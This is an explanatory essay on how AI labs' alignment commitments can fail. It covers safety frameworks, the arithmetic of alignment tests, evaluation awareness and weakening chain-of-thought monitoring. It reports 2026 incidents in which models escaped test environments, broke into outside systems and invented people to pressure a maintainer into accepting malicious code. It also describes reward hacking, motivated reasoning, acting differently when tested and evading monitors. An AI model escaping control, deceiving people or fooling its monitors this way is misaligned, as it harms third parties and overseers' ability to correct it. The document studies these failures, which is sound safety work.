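# How a single AI lab's alignment commitment can fail: overconfidence, ignored warnings and rivals who made no promise

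## What does a lab promise about alignment, and where can the promise fail?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts on the intentions and values its developers meant it to have, including when nobody is watching. No company yet knows how to guarantee this in its most capable models. Several frontier developers (the companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) have therefore made alignment commitments, which are public promises to hold back the training, use or release of a model unless they can show that it is safe enough. Many put the details in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework during 2025. Most of these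 policies are voluntary.

A promise like this is appealing because the people who build a model see it first and most closely, and they can stop before anyone else has access to it. But they also design the tests, and any delay hurts them.

### What alignment means in practice

Developers use the word "alignment" both for the property and for the work of producing it. A small invented case shows what its absence looks like. A coding model earns a reward in training whenever its program passes a set of tests, and it learns to edit the tests. It scores well and does nothing its trainers wanted. This takes no malice on the model's part. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes misalignment as a model's pursuit of an objective in ways that "violate human intent or established boundaries", and adds that neither consciousness nor bad intent is necessary. (Chris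 Lehane is the chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.)

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the model tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or run out, or when someone tries to lead it astray. A model could follow clear instructions well and still behave badly when its instructions are unclear.

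According to Pachocki, the hard part is generalisation. Engineers train a model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, not by writing its conduct line by line, and nobody can fully describe the resulting system's overall behaviour. Training can reward good behaviour only in the situations that come up in training, while a more capable model keeps encountering new ones. So a developer has to infer from incomplete evidence whether its model is aligned, because it cannot tell by looking inside the model. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

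### From training to release

During pretraining, a model first learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Alignment training happens largely during post-training, and usually another AI grades the model's actions against a written specification of good conduct.

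OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or instead of public release, and external deployment is release to customers and the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and the safeguards around it, before it moves to the next stage.

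The step from research to internal deployment gets little attention because customers don't see it. During research, OpenAI keeps its models in isolated environments because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, and that from then on it relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

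A lab's internal use of a model also shapes what it builds next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea and would also require that the public have access to the model during the wait. Such proposals respond to a plausible worry that a misaligned model writing code for its successor could pass on its faults before any customer has used it.

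Internal deployment can still help a lab find problems before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of one model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, after which it suspended access and strengthened the safeguards. But a promise that covers only release does not protect against failures during internal use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for this reason that safeguards must extend to risky uses "behind closed doors". Independent evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, even though much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally.

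### What the promises say, and who judges

The weakest sort of promise is a statement of principle. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) called it obvious that no developer should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to "robustly align and control" it. Few people would disagree, but OpenAI named no test of robust alignment, no judge of whether a developer had passed it, and no consequence for deploying anyway. It also did not say where superintelligence begins, so a developer could sincerely believe that the principle did not yet apply to its newest model.

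An if-then commitment, of the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed without safeguard Y", is more definite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains such commitments for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. OpenAI may not then deploy it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards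 that would be adequate.

The "if" in these if-then commitments concerns what a model can do. Alignment appears only in the "then", as one of several ways to meet the commitment. OpenAI can argue that a model will not cause severe harm of its own accord by showing that it applies human values in unfamiliar settings. It can also argue that the model is incapable of acting alone, that monitors would catch it in time, or that it lacks the access to do damage. These backup defences are sensible engineering, but they mean a developer can meet the terms of its commitment without being able to confirm that its model is aligned.

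OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

A promise to pause goes further, because it reaches back into development and need not wait for a listed capability to appear. Lehane wrote that, where the risk of proceeding was unacceptable, OpenAI would "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard". Pachocki pledged that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The word "unilaterally" matters a good deal, since it means stopping even if nobody else does. On the other hand, it is OpenAI that decides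 what counts as "unacceptable" or "needed", so the promise that asks most of the company is also rather vague about when it applies. (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a sharper trigger for a pause, which the company dropped in 2026, as Semafor reported.)

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It took these steps because its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because there were early signs that a coming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did reach that threshold, the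 first of its models to do so.

This is evidence that a commitment can change what a company does, even when, as OpenAI reported, the change brings great cost and delay to its research. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do without an incident pushing it to act. OpenAI itself also examined the model, interpreted the threshold and chose how long to pause.

OpenAI does not defend that arrangement as ideal, and Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that an aspiration, because each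 new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

### What has to go right

A developer's sincere promise to pause prevents harm only if the developer judges the model correctly, its leaders act on that judgement, and every other developer able to build such a model also holds back.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A careful company with honest leaders may release a dangerous model because its tests found no danger. At another company, leaders may overrule safety staff who correctly judged a model to be dangerous. A third company may recognize the danger and withhold its model, as it promised, but the harm still occurs when a rival that made no promise releases an equivalent model six months later.

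Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three conditions has a 90% probability of holding and that they are independent. The probability that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%, so there is more than a one-in-four chance that at least one fails. Even if perfect tests made correct judgement certain, the total would rise only to 81%. The 90% for rivals covers all of them together. If five other developers could build the model and each decided independently, each would need to have about a 98% probability of holding back.

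The assumption of independence is false, though, mainly because the fear that a rival might release something can do damage even if the rival never does.

One place the promise can fail is in judging the evidence about a model's safety, which is usually ambiguous. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold rests partly on "holistic judgment", so somebody has to decide how many worrying results are too many. If that person believes that another month of testing would hand the lead to a less careful company, they can honestly come to see an ambiguous result as reassuring. Rivals also affect the process formally, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it confirms that a competitor has released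 a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and find no meaningful increase in overall risk.

The same fear can influence leaders who accept that a model is unsafe. They can tell themselves that the world is better off with their flawed model than with somebody else's worse one. Pachocki offers a respectable version of this reasoning. He says the best argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but he warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument has some merit, since a company that falls far behind may be unable to defend anyone. But every developer can make the same argument at the same time by pointing to the others.

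In the illustration, dependence between the conditions doesn't necessarily make matters worse. If each condition still holds 90% of the time, the chance that all of them hold is between 70% and 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap. But pressure from a feared rival can lower the 90% itself, even before any rival has released anything. If that pressure cuts both the chance of a correct judgement and the chance that leaders act on it to 80%, while the chance that all rivals hold back stays at 90%, multiplying as before gives 58% instead of 73%.

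## How can a developer wrongly conclude that its model is aligned?

A promise to hold back an unsafe model has no effect if the developer believes the model is safe. Developers judge this by how the model behaves in tests and what it writes while it works, but a misaligned model can look the same as an aligned one in both.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and it runs a test that an aligned model would pass 99% of the time. How much a pass should reassure the developer depends on how often a misaligned model would pass the same test.

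If 10% of misaligned models and 99% of aligned models pass the test, it is informative. Among 200 models, half of them misaligned, 10 misaligned models and 99 aligned ones would pass. A pass would therefore cut the chance that a model is misaligned from 50% to about 9%.

Now suppose that a misaligned model can recognise the test and behaves well for the occasion, so that it passes 90% of the time. Then 90 misaligned models pass along with 99 aligned ones, and 90 out of 189 is about 48%. The developer sees exactly what it saw before, a pass, and has learned almost nothing. If q is the probability that a misaligned model passes, then

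chance of misalignment after a pass = 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5 × 0.99)

Developers can respond by running more tests, which works well if passing one test doesn't make a misaligned model more likely to pass the next. If a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each test, passing two independent tests lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 1%. But tests often share a flaw. Suppose eight out of nine misaligned models recognise and pass every test of a certain kind, while the ninth recognises none and has a 10% chance of passing each one. Misaligned models as a group still pass a single test 90% of the time. After a second pass, the chance of misalignment is 48%, and after ten passes it is about 50%, where the developer started. It rises because the early tests catch nearly every misaligned model that such tests can catch, while aligned models keep failing by accident, about one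 in ten of them by the tenth test.

A developer that distrusts its own test should still take a failure seriously. In the 90% case, ten misaligned models fail for every aligned model that does, so a model that fails has about a 91% chance of being misaligned.

The 50% starting point is arbitrary, and real misalignment comes in degrees and varies with circumstances. Developers also don't know q for their own models, and several things raise it without anyone noticing.

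### Good behaviour that stops where training stopped

Pachocki sees two ways to train good values into a model, both with known weaknesses, according to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智*, a Chinese summary of his essay *An Alien Mind*. One is to reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, but conduct learned this way breaks down easily in situations the training didn't cover. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face obeyed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the other principles they were supposed to follow.

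The other way is to rely on the idea of good conduct that a model absorbs from its pretraining text, and to encourage the model to stay close to it. This applies to more situations but becomes less reliable under heavy optimisation. When a model that seems broadly kind is pushed hard enough to solve difficult problems, it learns motivated reasoning and finds arguments that whatever would finish the task is allowed. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how its models generalise, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more capable AI.

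The people who write a model's tests think of much the same situations as the people who design its training, so a situation missing from the training is probably missing from the tests too. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The combination that turned out to matter was a mix of signs of simulation and signs of reality in an exercise with no legitimate solution, and Anthropic had never tested it.

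An alignment review can also be too short to reveal a problem. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored use inside the company. A 24-hour review will not find a failure that starts in hour 25 of a 30-hour task.

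### Reward hacking

A coding model that edits its own tests is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test objective in a way its designers did not intend. Whenever the scoring system does not detect the cheating, training strengthens it along with whatever else produced the score, and a developer watching the scores sees steady improvement.

The same behaviour can spoil a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, once ran a cybersecurity evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. UK AISI built a monitor to count such cheating across its evaluations, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. Any developer that counts its own models' cheating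 this way has the same problem, because it will record a successful cheat that the monitor misses as a legitimate success.

It is less clear how far training caused the more serious misconduct. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of biased reasoning it had seen in one of its models. It found examples of it in reinforcement-learning runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which counts against the idea that the training tasks rewarded them directly. Anthropic found no single root cause, and said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

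### The July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5

A UK AISI exercise went wrong in July 2026. The institute had asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs.

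In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The conditions were unusual because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

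During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken, a confusing test would explain the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary of the model's work from just before the attack to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

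After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it went back to the task, it attacked, and it did so in every sample even with 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section telling it outright not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

So the model could answer correctly about the situation and then act against its answer. A developer that tested alignment by asking questions would have got a good but misleading result. The fault was not limited to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended somewhat on the wording of the question.

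Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments the models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. In one, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Less capable Claude models used these arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from a pull towards finishing assigned tasks, though they lacked the details of training needed to check this.

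Anthropic's replays of a separate Mythos 5 incident were slightly more encouraging. The model stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, but weaker hints made little difference to its behavior. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is the ordinary way q gets large. The model needs no elaborate plan to deceive, because training may have taught it to be careful in situations that look like alignment tests.

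The follow-up to the July incident shows how hard this can make a result to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios that offered a chance to attack an uninvolved third party, and tested eight models in them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, and the newer Claude models raised it far more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies this as the point of disagreement between the institute and Anthropic, with improved training as the rival explanation.

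Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. A model that thinks its environment is fake may misbehave because it believes nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of the samples, and in 89% of them it wrote that its tool results were made up. It might be more careful on the real internet, or it might use the same excuse there, as Mythos 5 did with a real maintainer. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its environment is simulated. The arithmetic above supports this advice, provided that an aligned model would seldom fail such a test.

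By late 2026, it had become normal for models to suspect that they were being evaluated. UK AISI published its latest measurements on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

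Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 the month before and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported some of the figures behind the rating. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

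If Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5 but held back whenever it thought it was in a test, suspicion in 92% of scenarios would be enough to reduce the rate from 39% to 3.1%. The institute's figure of 96% makes that conceivable, but it comes from a different test, and a model can consider whether it is in a test without changing its behaviour because of it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic's own documentation. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases where awareness of a test was connected to a choice the model made. It found them in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If awareness had stopped the misconduct in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and had no effect in the rest,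 the misconduct rate would have fallen only from 39% to about 22%. Something else, presumably better training, would have to explain the remaining drop.

These rough calculations use figures from different tests, and the true value could fall outside their range, but they suggest that the improvement in Mythos 5.2 is partly real. They also show why cheema objects that Anthropic reported how common the awareness was but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, an outsider can't tell how much to discount the 3.1%.

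### When the written reasoning stops being informative

If tests are unreliable, a developer can try chain-of-thought monitoring, which means searching the reasoning that recent models write out as they work through hard problems for signs of bad intent. OpenAI has relied on it heavily. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of Pachocki's rationale, a model gets most of its ability from reasoning in words, so if training scores only the final result and not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad motive out of its reasoning.

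The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes Pachocki calling the method's reliability "progressively diminishing". One reason is that the reasoning now blends into conversation, which the company has to supervise, so training does put pressure on the reasoning. Another is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. GovAI adds that Astra can do more than GPT-5.6 without a chain of thought.

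UK AISI measured this last ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't see work the model does without writing. The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words.

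The developers acknowledge that their newer models are harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI on Astra's "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, but maintained that its reasoning was still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

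Monitoring a model's actions instead of its words helps, up to a point. UK AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only what they did. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. UK AISI was testing whether the model could get out unseen when it tried, whereas Anthropic's 3.1% comes from testing whether it would reach outside while doing other work.

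Even a readable chain of thought can mislead. Anthropic ran new monitors on records of its own incidents and found that those that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the AI monitor treated this as true. A monitor that looks for bad intentions won't find any if the model's reasoning contains a sincere-sounding excuse.

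Monitoring is still useful. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. UK AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions, and harmful plans that take long reasoning are still hard to hide. But in May 2026, after interviews with 25 experts, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warned that oversight could erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the relevant properties had weakened faster than the institute expected. A safety argument that relies on clean reasoning is therefore weaker for a 2026 model than for a 2025 one, even if the reasoning is equally clean.

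### AI that judges AI

A monitor that accepts another model's excuse is one example of how developers rely on AI to check AI. AI systems also grade alignment training and sort through test transcripts, because people can't keep up with the volume. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its published judgement of how dangerous its models are, even includes a section with Claude's review of the risk assessment.

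Using Claude as a judge is reasonable because it can read 9.2 million transcripts and Anthropic's staff cannot. But the judge may share a blind spot with the model it judges, especially when both come from the same developer and were trained on similar data. Their errors would then be correlated, as with the ten tests that a misaligned model recognises for the same reason, and a second AI opinion would add little to the first.

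AI judgement is also weak on exactly the questions where a developer most needs it. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model was barely distinguishable from a coin toss. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Models had improved enormously at mathematics and programming in the meantime, where a program can check the answer. (The human figure is a reminder that the experts don't agree with each other all that well either.)

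OpenAI has said it believes that more intelligent systems can help to align superintelligence, while conceding that this is unproven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of the race to build superhuman AI, calls this plan circular in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that nobody who lacks a solution to alignment can build an AI that will reliably try to find one. That seems too strong as a claim about every kind of help, because a developer can check many pieces of alignment work, such as a program that detects a known fault, without trusting the system that wrote them. The objection does apply to work that people can't check, and the *TASTE* results suggest that much of the important work is like this.

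### Fixing until the tests pass

When a model fails an alignment test, its developer changes the training and tests again. This is reasonable, but it makes the test less informative. A change may remove the cause of the failure, or it may only teach the model to behave well in situations resembling the test. If the developer keeps going until the model passes, even a misaligned model will eventually pass. In the terms of the example, q has risen towards 100%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the final pass.

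This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April assessment of Mythos Preview, has a section on the risks of "contamination" and "Goodharting". After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic added tests that target the same behaviour, including a faulty exercise with no legitimate solution. Future models ought to do well on these tests, partly because Anthropic now knows what to train for.

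The usual protection is a held-out test, which the developer keeps out of training and doesn't use to choose between fixes. On a new test of this kind, Anthropic found the lowest rates of biased reasoning in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, and found that more alignment training reduced the rate. This is better evidence than another pass on a familiar test. But each time a developer changes its plans in response to the score, the test becomes a little more like part of the training. A developer that releases a new model every month or two uses up good tests quickly, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that good tests are hard to invent in advance.

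### People who need the answer to be yes

The person who interprets a mixed set of test results usually works for the company, may own part of it, and knows that colleagues and customers are waiting for the model. These pressures can lead to motivated reasoning, which is at least as familiar in people as in Mythos 5. Staff question whether a test was realistic when the model fails it, but seldom when the model passes. If they look for flaws only in the bad results, they will explain away many of them over time, without anyone lying.

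Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that the pressure acts on whole companies. They say an honest estimate of total risk would frighten investors and lawmakers, so developers have a strong incentive not to produce one. That incentive is hard to deny, but they offer little direct evidence of motive, and vague safety policies could result from real ignorance as well as from convenience.

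In its first account of its own incidents, in July 2026, Anthropic judged that they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs and explaining that it had been in a hurry to disclose. The mistake need not have involved bad faith, and the company published the correction itself. Still, the first reading was the more comfortable one for Anthropic, and overturning it took months of further analysis.

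An organisation can settle into an assumption that suits its work even without a commercial interest. UK AISI, which sells nothing, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Small mistakes of judgement also do more harm when a model is more capable. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its "best-aligned" model and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains this with Anthropic's comparison to a skilled mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a novice but leads people to more dangerous places. A manager who hears "best-aligned yet" may wrongly take it to mean "safe enough".

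### How much confidence is reasonable?

Collman and colleagues, three researchers writing in their own names in a MIRI series, reviewed five safety frameworks dating from late 2023 to early 2025. Their main complaint was that the frameworks barely allowed for false negatives, which are dangerous models that pass assessment. A framework would describe the safeguards for models that "pose" a severe risk, but the company could act only on whether it had assessed them as posing one. The frameworks also stated no acceptable level of remaining risk and described no process for estimating it, whereas NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

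Collman and colleagues accept that any such number for AI would be a guess, but they want it published anyway so that other people can criticize it. They seem to be right, because a developer that has never tried to estimate how often a misaligned model would pass its tests can't tell whether a pass has lowered the probability of misalignment to 9% or left it at 48%.

Some of the criticism is out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report breaks its argument into separate claims and gives a degree of confidence for each. For example, it rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment, and it acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This is much closer to what the critics asked for. But the "very unlikely" rating rests partly on the alignment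 assessment of the models, so any flaws in those tests weaken the conclusion too.

The best evidence for optimism is that known faults can often be fixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents at Anthropic as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. If this carries over to frontier models, developers could fix known problems far faster than they do now. The newer Claude models' lower rates of misconduct also support optimism, even after a generous allowance for models recognizing that they are being tested.

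Pachocki also reports progress. According to 华尔街见闻, he considers GPT-6 Astra clearly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, however, Astra attacked a third party in 32% of samples and Sol in 7%. Part of this gap may be because Astra believed its tools were returning fabricated results, and OpenAI was presumably judging by a broader set of tests. Even so, two competent groups can rank the same two models in opposite orders, which makes "better aligned" an unreliable basis for a release decision.

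Pachocki did not think this progress was enough either. In the same essay, he said that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He and the optimists largely agree about known faults, but they disagree about how many serious faults remain unknown and whether anyone will find them before a model has the chance to do real damage. The automated researchers started with failures that people had already described and learned to measure. Anthropic had also described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in previous system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, but it did not foresee how far Mythos 5 would go.

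## What warnings did OpenAI have before its models attacked Hugging Face?

Sometimes a developer's own staff notice a serious fault in time, but the work continues anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. People inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before then.

Each warning failed to stop the test for a different reason. In late May, an internal team saw agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) communicating and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to, but nobody connected this with what came later. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert and decided that the test could continue. Some months before the attack, two employees had emailed executives that OpenAI was monitoring its models poorly during tests, but the executives put the release schedule first. OpenAI disclosed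 the events of May and June itself, while the press revealed the emails.

### The emails to executives

The last warning to become public was also the one that reached the highest level. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported on 29 September that two employees had warned in writing that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI then added no safeguards.

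The Times saw the emails, so there is little doubt that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees, whom the paper did not name. The Times dated the emails only to some months before the attack, so they may have been about earlier models than the ones that carried it out.

The employees were right about the monitoring, though. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests behind the attack, although they covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. They also said that OpenAI often ran several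 evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

The emails described a gap in monitoring but, as far as anyone has reported, did not predict that a model might break into another company. The executives were therefore weighing a vague risk against a definite date, which makes their reply easier to understand. It was still a poor reply, because monitoring is mainly useful for catching things that nobody has predicted.

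OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times article, he also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to move faster and said it had slowed some development. In these statements, he did not deny that the exchange took place.

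Employees also told the Times that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company ignored them or acted too slowly. In July, the security firm Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems, and the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, first responded with scorn. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who date internal complaints to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Much of this concerns protection against intruders rather than how models behave. It is fair evidence of how OpenAI tended to receive warnings, but only weak evidence of what it knew before July.

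### What staff saw in May and June

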